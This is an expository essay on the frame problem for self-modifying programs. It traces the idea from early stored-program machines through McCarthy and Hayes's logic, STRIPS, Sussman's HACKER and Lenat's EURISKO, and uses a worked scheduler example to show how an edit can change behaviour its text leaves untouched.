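# The Frame Problem for Self-Modifying Programs

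## Self-modifying programs and the question of what a change leaves untouched

A self-modifying program is a program that changes its own code, rules, instructions or learned weights (the numbers a neural network adjusts during training) and behaves differently afterwards. Whoever changes a program has to predict both what the change will do and what it will leave as it was. The second is usually the bigger job, since most edits should change only a few parts of a program. A person editing code can rely on colleagues, tests and a general feel for the system, while a program editing itself can use only what somebody built into it and what it has since learned.

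A similar difficulty arises in logic. In 1969, the early AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe actions in formal sentences and found that they had to list, case by case, the things each action did not change. They named this the frame problem. Philosophers later used the name more broadly, so it now refers to several different problems.

### Code stored as data

Programs can rewrite themselves because computers keep instructions in the same memory as the numbers they work on. *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) traces this arrangement to a 1945 design for EDVAC, which circulated under John von Neumann's name. Operators of the earlier ENIAC had set up each program with cables and switches. EDVAC would store instructions as digits in memory, so whatever could overwrite a number could in principle overwrite an instruction.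 John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two designers, told a Harvard symposium in 1947 that on such machines "one set of instructions can be used to modify another set of instructions".

At first, programs had to modify themselves. Von Neumann's 1945 design had no conditional branch instruction and no other way to step through a table. To add up a hundred numbers, a program would repeat a single instruction, "add the number at address 500", and after each addition change the address to 501, then 502, and so on. One bit in each word of memory marked it as instruction or data, and the hardware let a transfer into an instruction word overwrite only its address. A program could therefore change which number an "add" used, but could not turn the "add" into a "subtract" or a jump.

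Later machines dropped the restriction, and most of the need for programs to modify themselves soon disappeared. Designers added proper branch instructions, and the Manchester Mark 1 introduced the index register, a small store that supplies the changing part of an address. Programs became shorter, faster and easier to debug, and programmers came to regard code that rewrites itself while running as bad practice. The University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers* notes that self-alteration was the benefit people saw immediately in 1948, but that programmers rarely use it today. Self-modification survived in systems software because a loader, for instance, has to put instructions into memory before they can run.

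### From self-modification to reflective bootstrapping

Stepping an address from 500 to 501 is a simple kind of self-modification, since the programmer knows every value in advance. A more ambitious program would choose its own changes in order to get better at something. Turing (1950) raised this idea in reply to the objection that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that a machine might help to make up its own programs or "predict the effect of alterations in its own structure". He added that it could also observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs accordingly. He considered both possible in the near future.

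A program can either predict the effects of an edit before making it or observe them afterwards. Observation works only if the program survives the edit and can distinguish a good result from a bad one.

Turing also recognized how hard prediction could be. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to an untried number. A program that can read its own code is better placed than an observer who sees only the answers, but by less than one might think, because it can have the code without having worked out what the code will do. Turing remarked elsewhere in the same paper that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, falsely, that all the consequences of a fact spring to mind together with the fact.

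In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) wrote that for a system to evolve intelligence of a human order, all but the most routine aspects of its behaviour had to be improvable, and "in particular, the improving mechanism should be improvable". This requirement is the core of reflective bootstrapping, open-ended self-improvement in which a program inspects and rewrites itself and each improvement helps it find the next. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which McCarthy discussed, modified itself by adjusting the weights it gave to various features of a position. But Samuel had written the facilities for adjusting those weights, and the program did not improve them as it got better at checkers.

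Whether such a process keeps going depends on how many further improvements each one leads to. Turing compared minds to atomic piles. In a pile below the critical size, a disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away; above that size it grows. He was talking about ideas, but the same arithmetic applies to improvements. If each improvement leads on average to 0.8 of a further one, ten initial improvements will produce a total of fifty, including the first ten, before the process stops. For growth without limit, the average has to stay at one or higher. An edit that causes unnoticed damage to the machinery for finding edits lowers this average.

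McCarthy also worried that small changes in code seldom correspond to small, interesting changes in behaviour. He compared this to a genetic code written as a set of blueprints, in which a mutation would usually produce "a wart or a failure of parts to meet". In response, he proposed the advice taker, a program that would store its knowledge as declarative sentences and improve when someone told it something new. He argued that the effect of a new sentence depends less on the system's previous state than the effect of a new command does, so the person giving advice need not know the program's internal workings. However, the program itself must then deduce what follows from the new sentence and determine which of its old sentences still hold.

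### Three problems that share a name

Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, observes that there are many views of what the frame problem is. Three of them can be distinguished using an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, in which a robot takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. The first is the logical frame problem, which is how to state in logic facts such as that the tea-pot stays where it was, without a separate axiom for every action and every thing that action leaves unchanged. McCarthy's 1980 note *The Frame Problem in the 1980s* describes it as expressing, in some formal system, common-sense knowledge of what remains constant when changes occur. The second is how to predict indirect effects, or ramifications. If a spoon was resting in the cup, it has moved too, although the robot never acted on it. To predict this, the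 robot needs the direct effect (the cup has moved) and another fact (the spoon is in the cup). The third, the relevance problem, is how the robot comes to consider the spoon at all, among everything it believes about the kitchen, the date and the temperature, without examining each belief in turn. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Daniel Dennett had this problem in mind when they wrote of the frame problem.

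In *Cognitive Wheels* (1987), Dennett acknowledged that he was stretching the term. McCarthy and Hayes meant a narrow problem about representation, while he used their name for "the whole pudding", a phrase he had from Hayes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* objects that, on the broad reading, the frame problem soon becomes indistinguishable from the problem of formalising common sense in general, and loses its connection to the new logical problems that researchers had discovered. The encyclopedia's entry on the frame problem judges the logical version more or less solved, but this does not mean that a program can now foresee the side effects of its own edits, as a reader who takes the name to cover all three problems might conclude. A logic can state economically that everything stays the same unless something changes it, and still leave open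 what that something will affect.

An action with few direct effects can start a long chain of indirect ones that is hard to foresee. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, starts from the example of someone flipping a switch, which directly changes only the switch's position. But the light goes out, a person stumbles against a chair in the dark, the chair falls into a television set, and the implosion sets off the fire alarm. Nothing in the description of the action ("the switch is now down") indicates that the alarm will go off.

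### A scheduler that rounds its scores

Programs also have chains of this kind. For example, a small scheduler, a program that selects which task to do next, might have four procedures. *Score* gives a task a number. *Pick* calls *score* on each task in a list and returns the first task with the highest score. *Stop* determines when the run ends, and *log* records whatever *pick* chose. Suppose three tasks are waiting, listed in the order C, B, A.

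The program now edits *score* so that it rounds to whole numbers. Perhaps the decimals looked like needless detail.

| Task, in list order | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6.9 | 7 |
| B | 7.2 | 7 |
| A | 7.4 | 7 |

Before the edit, *pick* chose A, which had the highest score. After the edit, all three tasks score 7, and *pick* chooses the first of them, C. C used to come last and now goes first, although the code of *pick* has not changed.

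In one sense, the edit left *pick* untouched, because its text is the same as before. The text of *stop* and *log* is also unchanged. A file comparison takes a moment and shows with certainty that only *score* differs, but it checks only the text.

"Untouched" can also mean that a procedure still meets its specification, the statement of what it is supposed to do. *Log* is supposed to record whatever *pick* chose, so it was correct when it wrote A and is correct now that it writes C. This sense covers only what the specification states, so whether *pick* passes depends on the wording. It still meets the specification "return the first task with the highest score", but it would now fail "return the most valuable task" if the decimals had really measured value.

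In the remaining sense, a procedure is unchanged if it does what it did before when given the same input. *Pick* has changed in this sense, because the same list of tasks used to yield A and now yields C. *Log* has not, since it still writes A when given A. This kind of change is hard to detect, because reading *pick* alone or *score* alone will not reveal it. One has to consider the rounding, the closeness of the three scores, the rule for ties and the order of the list together. The order began to affect the choice only after the edit, because no two tasks had the same score before.

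The effect could easily escape notice. If the list had run A, B, C, *pick* would still have chosen A. If the scores had been 9.1, 6.2 and 3.8, rounding would have produced no tie, and the order of the list would not have mattered. Two scores more than a whole point apart can never round to the same number, so a programmer who tested the edit only on tasks with well-separated scores would see nothing wrong. Those tests would show only that behaviour is the same on the lists tried.

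A change in behaviour is not always a fault. If the scores are rough guesses, a difference of half a point between A and C may mean nothing, and rounding might be an improvement. An edit that changed no behaviour could make a program shorter or faster but could not make it choose better. A self-modifying program therefore cannot simply forbid changes in behaviour. It has to distinguish desirable changes from undesirable ones, which requires some information about what each procedure is for.

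A side effect can do more damage if the tasks on the list are themselves edits to the scheduler. Rounding the scores then changes which improvement the program tries next, and C, once installed, may alter *score* or *pick* again. Besides producing wrong answers, as it would in an ordinary program, the side effect can also damage the process meant to find and repair them.

### The historical question

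From the 1970s onwards, several researchers built programs that rewrote parts of themselves. These were symbolic programs, which work on explicit rules and expressions. The best known is EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering new rules of thumb. None of them kept improving indefinitely. The frame problem is one possible explanation. If the programs could not foresee what their edits would disturb, errors could have piled up until progress stopped. But something else may have stopped them first.

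The rival explanations predict different failures. If side effects were the barrier, some programs should have had useful edits available but failed because those edits broke things that had worked before. If the barrier was something else, a program could have stalled even when every edit did what it was meant to do, because it had run out of edits worth making or could not recognise a good one. McCarthy had pointed to a cause of this second kind in 1959, when he wrote that among all the behaviours a program could represent and try out, the density of interesting ones is "incredibly low".

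Turing's other route complicates this further, because a program that can try an edit on a copy of itself, watch what happens and throw the copy away does not have to predict every effect beforehand. The frame problem was therefore the specific barrier only if the early programs predicted badly and trial and error could not make up for it, whether because trials took too much time or computation, because the damage showed too late, or because the programs had no reliable way to notice it.

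## The frame problem in logic, 1969 to 1973

To predict the effects of its own edits, a program needs a notation for describing them. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) developed such a notation for actions in general. The paper's proposed "reasoning program" would hold its beliefs as sentences of logic, search for a strategy that it could prove would reach its goal, and then carry out that strategy. It would also hold sentences describing what its own subroutines did. If it rewrote a subroutine, it would have to find out which of those sentences were still true.

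### A telephone call that cannot be proved

In this notation, a situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so the program works with individual facts about it. A fluent is a property or quantity whose value can differ between situations, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. Formally, it is a function from situations to values. The function *result(p, a, s)* gives the situation that results when person *p* carries out action *a* in situation *s*. For example, a law about opening safes is that if *p* is at a safe in *s* and has a key that fits it, the safe is open in *result(p, open the safe with the key, s)*.

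McCarthy and Hayes tried the notation on a simple plan. One person wants to talk to another, so he looks up her number in the telephone book and dials it. In the initial situation, *s0*, he has the book and a telephone, the book lists her, and she is at home. Looking up the number leads to situation *s1*, in which he knows it. The law for dialling is that if he dials her number in any situation where he has a telephone and she is at home, they will be in conversation.

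The proof breaks down at *s1*, when he is to dial. The premises establish only that he has a telephone and she is at home in *s0*, and no axiom implies that either fact still holds after he looks up the number.

To repair the proof, McCarthy and Hayes lengthened the law for looking up a number. They added that the caller would still have whatever he had before, and that the person he wanted to call would still be wherever she was. They called these additions "quite ad hoc". Statements that an action leaves a fluent unchanged are now known as frame axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the need for them with an object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. The laws for painting and moving alone imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither law rules out that moving things changes their colour.

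### Forty-eight statements about a scheduler

McCarthy and Hayes warned that with *n* actions and *m* fluents, one might have to write down *mn* conditions, one for each pairing of an action with a fluent it leaves unchanged. This is the maximum, since a pairing in which the action does change the fluent needs an effect law instead. Most actions change very few fluents, so the actual number is usually close to *mn*.

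Suppose the scheduler that rounds its scores has four possible edits, one to each of its procedures, and tracks three properties of each procedure: its text, whether it meets its specification, and what it returns for a given input. That makes 12 properties and 4 × 12 = 48 statements. If the specification of *score* requires only a number and that of *pick* requires only the first task with the highest score, the 12 statements about the rounding edit are as follows.

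| Procedure | Text | Meets its specification | Output for the same input |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Score* | changed | still does | changed |
| *Pick* | same | still does | changed for the list C, B, A |
| *Stop* | same | still does | same |
| *Log* | same | still does | same |

Nine of the 12 are true non-effects. Adding a fifth procedure with its own edit raises the total from 48 statements to 5 × 15 = 75, and a program with 100 procedures would need 100 × 300 = 30,000.

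McCarthy's 1986 draft *The Frame Problem Today* uses the example of a general database of common-sense knowledge, for which writing *mn* axioms would be unreasonable and perhaps infeasible. McCarthy added that people must manage without these axioms, because they are not aware of knowing large numbers of such facts and leave them out when describing an action to someone else.

For a program that edits itself, writing out the sentences is arguably a smaller difficulty than determining which of them are true. A computer can print 30,000 sentences in a moment. But "Rounding the scores leaves the choice of *pick* unchanged" is false unless we add the condition that no task ahead of the old winner in the list rounds to the same score as the winner. To find that condition, the program has to predict the side effect.

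### The frame as a set of variables

McCarthy and Hayes saw two possible solutions and briefly mentioned a third. The first, which they worked out in most detail, was to attach a number of fluents to a "frame" and describe an action by listing the fluents it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged". According to McCarthy's 1986 draft, the name came from the co-ordinate frames of geometry.

The model for the frame was the state vector in McCarthy's *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, a paper of 1962 that he reissued in 1996. A program's state vector is the set of values that its variables have at a given moment. McCarthy wrote *c(u, ξ)* for the value of variable *u* in state *ξ*, and *a(v, α, ξ)* for the state that results from giving variable *v* the value *α*. The two functions obey this law:

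*c(u, a(v, α, ξ)) = α* if *u* and *v* are the same variable, and *c(u, ξ)* otherwise.

In words, after an assignment to *v*, the variable *v* has its new value and every other variable keeps its old one. This equation replaces all the frame axioms for assignments, however many variables there are. McCarthy and Hayes proposed treating ordinary actions the same way. When a person *p* walks to a place *y*, the action becomes, roughly, the assignment *location(p) := y*, and it follows directly that the person still has a telephone.

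The law fits the texts of the scheduler's procedures very well. If each text is a variable, rounding the scores assigns a new value to the text of *score* and leaves the texts of *pick*, *stop* and *log* unchanged. Across the four possible edits, the equation settles 16 of the 48 statements, 4 changes and 12 non-effects.

The law cannot settle the other 32, because they do not concern independent variables. What *pick* returns for a list depends on the text of *pick*, the text of *score* and the list. If a programmer stored "the choice of *pick*" as a separate variable, the law would falsely imply that *pick* still chooses A after the edit. McCarthy and Hayes noted the general difficulty that parts of a situation that change independently in some circumstances are dependent in others. They suggested that the nested blocks of the programming language ALGOL might help, but did not develop the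 idea.

Another of McCarthy's laws, that assignments to two different variables give the same final state in either order, has a similar limit. Two edits to different procedures therefore produce the same program text in either order if both edits are fixed beforehand. But if a program uses *score* and *pick* to choose its second edit after installing the first, the order can matter a great deal.

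McCarthy kept using frames in another draft (McCarthy, 1987), where he wrote an axiom for painting a block in terms of the "local" state vector of a single frame. He argued that logical proofs of persistence need not be long, and that their length depends on which things the formalism treats as objects.

### What a program can find out about itself

A program has one advantage over the man with the telephone. In a short passage on the meaning of "can", McCarthy and Hayes pointed out that a programmer can easily give a program much more powerful introspection than a person has. The program can inspect all of its memory, including its own code, and can slowly simulate what it would do with given initial data. Unlike the universe, a program's memory is small enough to describe completely.

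Simulation makes some frame axioms unnecessary. The scheduler could run a copy of itself with the rounded scores on the list C, B, A and find that *pick* now returns C, without needing a statement about whether *pick* has changed. But a simulation, like any other test, covers only the data it is run on.

McCarthy and Hayes distinguished three meanings of the claim that a program can achieve some goal. In the weakest, there is a subprogram that would fit in memory and achieve the goal if it were loaded and run, whether or not the program knows of it. A stronger meaning requires that the subprogram's success follow from information in memory by a proof the program can check. The strongest requires that the program's normal problem-solving procedure will find the subprogram once the program takes on the goal.

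These meanings distinguish the reasons a self-improving program might stall. A better version of *score* may exist and fit in memory, but the scheduler's search would never find it. Or the search may find it, but the scheduler may be unable to prove that it is safe to install. A solution to the frame problem would help with the proof but would do little to help the search find the right edit.

### Hayes's bricks and his rules for carrying facts forward

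Hayes returned to the subject in *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), where he defined the problem broadly enough to cover any change to a representation. By that definition, editing a program's stored rules raises a frame problem just as a robot's movement does.

His example was a set of toy bricks. A simple law of motion, his term for a law that relates one situation to the next, might be that if nothing is on brick *x* or brick *y*, then after someone moves *x* onto *y*, *x* is on *y*. A child who learns this also assumes that the other bricks stay put. In logic, that assumption needs a frame axiom: any brick other than *x* that was on brick *z* is still on *z*. Colour needs another axiom, and so does every other property.

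Hayes looked for a frame rule, which would be more general than a list of axioms. A frame rule is a rule of inference for concluding that a statement true in one situation is still true in the next, provided a stated condition is met. The proposals he compared differ mainly in this condition. (The frame rule of separation logic, a much later system for reasoning about programs, is a different rule.)

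One possibility is to divide the frame into blocks, such as one for positions and another for colours. If an event affects only the position block, any statement about colours alone carries over. But moving one brick affects the position block, so the positions of all the other bricks come into doubt as well. Giving each brick its own block seems better, but it is unclear where "*x* is on *y*" belongs, since it concerns two bricks.

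Causal connection gives a finer condition. A statement about an object carries over if the object has no causal connection with anything the event changes. Two towers of bricks at opposite ends of a room are unconnected, so an event that changes one does not affect the other. But somebody has to supply the facts about what is connected to what, and the program has to prove that two things are unconnected before it can conclude that a statement carries over. Those facts can also change, since putting a brick on a tower connects that brick to the ones below.

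In a program, the record of which procedures call which others already provides a map of connections. It would correctly mark *pick* as possibly affected when *score* changes, but it would do so for every list of tasks, including those on which *pick* behaves exactly as before. If *pick* calls *score* and half the program calls *pick*, the rule can guarantee very little.

MICRO-PLANNER, a programming language for problem solving, took a more direct approach. It kept its current facts in a database, and each fact stayed there until an instruction erased it, so no frame axioms were needed. A programmer could also write procedures to deal with the consequences of an erasure. If the search for a plan failed and backed up, the system restored the facts it had erased and removed those it had added. However, out-of-date conclusions also stayed in the database until they were erased. A stored fact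 that *pick* chooses A would remain after the scores were rounded unless a programmer had foreseen the need to erase it.

### STRIPS and the facts nobody listed

The best-known method of this kind came from a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a planner that used a theorem prover only to answer questions about one state of the world at a time. To get from one state to the next, it used lists. For the action of pushing an object from place *m* to place *n*, these are:

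- **Precondition:** the robot is at *m*, and the object is at *m*.
- **Delete list:** the robot is at *m*; the object is at *m*.
- **Add list:** the robot is at *n*; the object is at *n*.

Every sentence that is not on the delete list stays in the model. Fikes and Nilsson later named this the "STRIPS assumption" in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), meaning that an operator affects only the aspects of the world that its lists explicitly mention.

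The method depends on the lists being correct. Moving the robot, for example, also changes the direction it is facing. That direction need not appear among the action's parameters, so the person who wrote the operator had to remember to delete the old value. Derived facts are harder to handle. If one box is at a certain point and another is a short distance away, the planner may conclude that they are next to each other and store that conclusion. When the robot pushes one of the boxes across the room, the delete list covers the box's old position but not the stored conclusion.

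To deal with this, Fikes and Nilsson declared certain predicates, such as an object's position, to be primitive. An action's delete list had to cover every primitive fact the action made false. The planner stored each derived fact with the primitive facts it depended on, and checked that these were all still in the model before using the derived fact.

This partly solves the scheduler's problem. Suppose it has stored "*pick* chooses A" and recorded the texts of *score* and *pick* and the order of the list as supporting facts. After the edit, the old text of *score* is gone, so the scheduler correctly stops relying on the conclusion, but it still has to compute that *pick* now chooses C. It will also discard many conclusions that remain true, because any change to the text of *score*, even a corrected comment, has the same effect. And if the original record left out a supporting fact, a false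 conclusion can pass the check.

In 1993, Fikes and Nilsson wrote that STRIPS assumed that only one action could happen at a time and that nothing changed except through the planned actions. They called its "solution" to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and said that it took many years for anyone to make the ideas precise.

Their robot, Shakey, could not rely on prediction in any case, because its actions often led to a state that the planner had not predicted. For each step of a plan, Fikes and Nilsson computed a "kernel", the set of sentences that must be true at that point for the rest of the plan to succeed. After every action, a monitor checked whether the goal already held, then whether the last kernel held, then each earlier kernel in turn. It resumed the plan at the first match and called for a new plan if there was none. Like Turing's approach, this method relies on observing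 results, but here the plan determines which results to observe. The monitor treated Shakey's sensor readings as correct. The same assumption is less justified for a program that edits itself, since an edit might damage the code that does the checking.

### Keeping whatever stays consistent

The remaining method first assumes that everything true before an action is still true afterward, then adds the action's direct effects and removes old statements until no contradiction is left. It is attractive because nobody has to list the indirect effects; removing the contradictions reveals them. McCarthy and Hayes had mentioned this idea in 1969, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory of hypothetical reasoning, but had not investigated it in detail. Hayes included it in his comparison.

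One weakness is that there may be several ways to restore consistency. Before the rounding edit, the scheduler might believe that *pick* returns the first task with the highest score, that the list runs C, B, A, and that *pick* chooses A. After the edit, all three tasks score 7, and the four statements cannot all be true. The right repair is to drop "*pick* chooses A", but concluding that *pick* now works differently, or that the list has changed its order, would also restore consistency. Logic alone does not determine which repair to choose, so somebody has to supply a further ranking of the program's beliefs.

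The method also depends on detecting contradictions. In ordinary predicate logic, no procedure can decide in every case whether a set of sentences is consistent. In a related proposal, McCarthy and Hayes admitted that a rule requiring such a test is non-computable, and suggested settling for whatever a particular proof procedure could show. Even a perfect test would miss some errors. If the scheduler believed that *pick* chooses A but held no belief about how *pick* handles ties, the new scores would not contradict any of its beliefs, so the false belief would stay.

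### Whether edits make small, local changes

Despite these weaknesses, Hayes had reason to hope for a general solution because most events make small, local changes. Moving a brick changes almost nothing else in the room. All the methods he compared rely on this in some way. If a typical action altered half of all fluents, a delete list would be half as long as the description of the world, and assuming that a fluent stayed the same would be wrong half the time. Even some ordinary events are exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that detonating a bomb affects most properties of most objects in a room.

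In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes gave an argument that helps explain why we can usually think about people and physical objects separately. They imagined the world as a machine with a fixed number of possible states. One can always describe such a machine as two smaller machines sending signals to each other, by laying out its states in a grid and treating the rows as the states of one part and the columns as the states of the other. For most machines, though, the two parts would need many different signals. Only a few machines divide into parts that interact weakly, and people and physical objects are parts of this kind.

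Whether a program has such parts depends on who built it. Programmers try to create them by writing procedures that exchange only a few values. *Score*, for example, passes only numbers to *pick*. This limits where a side effect can spread, and *stop* is safe from the rounding edit because it uses neither the scores nor the choice. But even a small side effect can still matter a lot where it does spread. A difference of 0.1 in C's score moved it from last place to first.

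The size of an edit is also a poor guide to the size of its effect. McCarthy and Hayes criticised R. M. Friedberg's experiments of the late 1950s, which attempted to evolve computer programs by random mutation. They wrote that the desired changes in behaviour often do not correspond to small changes in the machine-language text, a criticism close to McCarthy's 1959 complaint about small changes in code. A useful edit may therefore have to alter several procedures at once, in which case even its direct effects occur in more than one place.

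So edits are local in their text but only sometimes local in their behaviour, depending largely on how widely the rest of the program uses the edited part. In a program of 100 procedures, a change to one that no other procedure calls is unlikely to do harm elsewhere, while a change to a comparison routine that all the others call could affect every one of them. The comparison routine is also a better target for a program trying to improve itself, because all the other procedures would benefit from the improvement. The edits with the most potential benefit are therefore likely to be among the least local, especially edits to the procedures that choose and test further edits, since every later improvement depends on them.

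## Early programs that rewrote their own procedures, 1973 to 1983

In the year that Hayes compared frame rules on paper, Gerald Sussman of MIT was building HACKER, a program that wrote short procedures for stacking toy blocks, ran them to find faults, and repaired them. Sussman (1973) remarked in *Progress Report* that the idea of an automatic programmer "holds the promise of massive bootstrapping", but he set that promise aside. EURISKO, which Lenat conceived in 1976, could edit its own rules and control loop. A bad edit could therefore spoil the machinery that chose its next edit, rather than a plan for moving blocks as in HACKER.

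### HACKER and the missing prerequisite

Sussman observed that programmers usually start with a program that almost does the job and change it until it does. He therefore treated writing a program as a kind of debugging.

HACKER began with one procedure for putting a block X on a block Y. The procedure called a primitive operation, PUTON, which could lift only one block at a time. A comment attached to the call listed its prerequisites: X must have nothing on top of it, and Y must have room for X. At first, the procedure did nothing to meet them.

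Sussman traced what happened when A and B stood on the table, C stood on A, and the goal was to have A on B:

1. The procedure called PUTON, which failed and returned an error message about an unsatisfied prerequisite: C was on A.
2. HACKER worked back from the error to the comment, tested the conditions in it and found that A did not have a clear top.
3. It took a standard coding trick for achieving several conditions together, and inserted instructions to clear A and make room on B before the call to PUTON.
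4. It ran the patched procedure, which stopped at once, because HACKER had no procedure for clearing a block. HACKER looked up the definition of "clear" (no block is on it) and wrote a loop that moves each block it finds there to some other place.
5. The loop moved C to the table, using the original procedure to do so, and A then went onto B.

The new clearing procedure was more general than the problem that prompted it, since it could also clear a block with a stack on top. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) describes an "Answer Library" where HACKER kept successful procedures, indexed by the type of problem they solve. HACKER wrote a new procedure only when nothing in the library applied, and might then generalise it and add it to the library.

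HACKER made all these edits to procedures for moving blocks. Its own code was in the same programming language, CONNIVER, but in Sussman's examples the coding tricks and debugging routines stayed as he had written them. He hoped that about 50 coding tricks would cover almost all knowledge of programming. Keeping this code fixed limited the harm a bad patch could do, because the code that detected errors was never the code being repaired. It also ruled out reflective bootstrapping, since HACKER could improve its library of block-moving procedures with practice but not its ability to debug them.

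### Protected goals

After the patched procedure cleared A, its next step, making room on B, could have put something back on A. To guard against this, HACKER followed each achieved subgoal with an instruction to protect it. If a later step undid a protected subgoal, HACKER treated that as a bug. The procedure removed its protections when it no longer needed them.

A frame axiom would state in advance that making room on B leaves A clear. Protection instead detects when a step violates a fact, but only if that fact is on its list. If a step dismantled a tower that no goal mentioned, HACKER would not flag it.

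Protection could also affect which repair HACKER chose. In another of Sussman's examples, A and B both have to go on C, but C is too small to hold B while A sits in the middle. HACKER has protected "A is on C", so instead of taking A off again to make room, it pushes A to a corner.

That patch works for this problem but is still a poor one. If another block had been standing on A, HACKER would have had trouble pushing the two together. HACKER's sign of trouble is that A has moved twice in a row. It lets the run finish, then changes the first instruction to put A in the corner straight away. Sussman had not yet coded the debugging knowledge for this part, so the example shows his design, not a completed run. The design depends on his having thought of double moves as a warning sign, and it would have missed a bad patch that moved each block once.

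### Three blocks in the wrong order

Protection can reveal that two goals conflict without showing how to reconcile them. Sussman found a three-block problem that exposed this limitation, and Tate (1975) analysed it step by step in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*. Block C starts on block A, and block B is alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

HACKER assumed that it could achieve the two goals one after the other. Taking "A on B" first, it moved C to the table and put A on B. It then had to put B on C, but A was now on B, and clearing B would undo the protected goal. So HACKER went back and tried the goals in the opposite order. It put B on C while C was still standing on A. To put A on B it now had to clear A, which meant taking the other two blocks off and breaking up "B on C". This was a second violation. HACKER responded by allowing the violation, and Tate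 gives the resulting plan:

- **HACKER's plan:** clear A, put A on B, clear B, put B on C, put A on B.
- **The shortest plan:** clear A, put B on C, put A on B.

HACKER built the tower, but with two wasted steps. Completing the two goals one at a time, in either order, cannot give the shortest plan, which is to clear A for the first goal, achieve the second, and then finish the first. Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, used the violations to decide how to reorder its steps. When clearing A destroyed "B on C", it moved the clearing of A ahead of that goal and tried again. It found the three-step plan in about two seconds of computer time.

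The mistake was easy to undo because blocks can be moved again. Tate pointed out that repeating a goal helps only if the goal is still achievable after the interaction. He mentioned swapping the values of two registers, small stores inside a computer, as another problem with interacting goals. Copying the first register into the second erases the second's old value, and no later step can recover it unless the program saved it somewhere. A program that overwrites its only copy of a working procedure likewise can't recover that procedure.

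### EURISKO's editable rules

EURISKO's predecessor, AM, explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat (1980), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, argued that heuristics are a field of knowledge like any other, so a program could use heuristics to discover new ones. He saw no need for a separate level of rules about rules. Even the top-level control loop could consist of rules, which he expected to change occasionally and very slowly.

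Greiner wrote in *Overview of EURISKO* (1981) that the program represented its own components the same way it represented facts about a subject, and that the same functions could edit both. Users were still making almost all the significant changes, but he expected EURISKO to begin improving itself "in the near term".

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) gives the main account. In the program it describes, every concept, rule and kind of property was a unit, a record with named slots. Researchers also call such records frames, a usage unrelated to the frame problem. One slot, Worth, held a number up to 1,000 that reflected how useful the unit had been. At first each rule kept its code in two large slots, IF and THEN, which often ran to more than a page, and rules that edited other rules produced terrible results. Lenat gradually replaced the two slots with dozens of narrower ones, and the average piece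 of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. One slot held a quick test of whether a rule might be relevant, another held a slower test of whether it was, and others held different kinds of action. Edits to these short pieces produced usable rules far more often.

The control loop was also a unit. It selected something, carried it out and examined the result. Three nested versions of this loop chose a topic, then a task within the topic, then a rule for the task.

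Lenat also limited how far the effects of an edit could spread. Rules referred to a concept's properties without specifying whether the program stored the values or computed them from other slots, so EURISKO could reorganise its storage without changing the rules. When it worked on circuit design, for example, the Parts slot filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, and EURISKO split it into separate slots for gates, doped regions and so on. A rule that uses a device's parts can still work after such a split, provided that something defines Parts as the combined contents of the new slots.

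### The half-frame problem

EURISKO kept its waiting tasks on agendas, lists ordered by rating. Each rating rested on recorded reasons for doing the task, and those reasons could go out of date while the task waited. Recomputing every rating before each choice would have been safe, but Lenat noticed that he could avoid it. Old reasons often lapsed during the selection while new ones rarely appeared, so ratings almost always fell or stayed the same. He called this the "half-frame problem" because it resembled McCarthy and Hayes's frame problem in a world where things change in only one direction.

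Suppose that four tasks are waiting. The program has the stored ratings and could find out the current ones, at some cost.

| Task | Stored rating | Current rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 500 |
| 2 | 700 | 680 |
| 3 | 650 | 600 |
| 4 | 400 | 390 |

EURISKO recomputes the rating of task 1 and gets 500. That is below the 700 stored for task 2, so task 1 goes back into the list between tasks 3 and 4, and task 2 is now at the top. EURISKO recomputes task 2's rating and gets 680, which is still above the 650 stored for task 3, so it starts work on task 2. It has recomputed two of the four ratings. Task 3's rating has dropped to 600, but EURISKO does not need to recompute it, because that rating cannot have risen above 650.

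Let *sᵢ* be the stored rating of task *i* and *cᵢ* its current rating. If ratings never rise, *cᵢ ≤ sᵢ* for every task. The procedure stops when it finds a task *k* whose current rating is at least as high as every other task's stored rating. Then *cₖ ≥ sᵢ ≥ cᵢ* for every other task *i*, so no other task has a higher current rating. In the worst case the program has to recompute every rating, but it can usually stop after a few.

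The guarantee fails if ratings can rise. Suppose other work has made task 4 much more valuable, and its current rating is 900. Its stored rating still puts it at the bottom of the list. Because the program checks only the top, it never recomputes task 4's rating and chooses task 2, rated 680. To avoid this error, the program must either recompute every rating or have whatever raises task 4's value update its stored rating at the same time.

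Lenat's design included an arrangement of the second kind. When a task failed, EURISKO could put it back on the agenda along with new tasks that might help it succeed. If one of the new tasks succeeded, the original's rating was supposed to rise. This works because the program records which task each new one is meant to help. It does not protect against a rise in rating that nobody has linked to its cause.

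An edit to the rating procedure can raise some ratings and lower others. When the scheduler rounded its scores, A and B fell to 7, but C rose to 7. EURISKO's method would recompute A, find it below B's stored 7.2, then recompute B and choose it. It would leave C at its old 6.9 and miss the tie that puts C first. The shortcut therefore works for tasks that grow stale under a fixed rating method, but a program that improves its rating method has to give it up, at least until it has recomputed the whole list.

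### Changes noticed only on use

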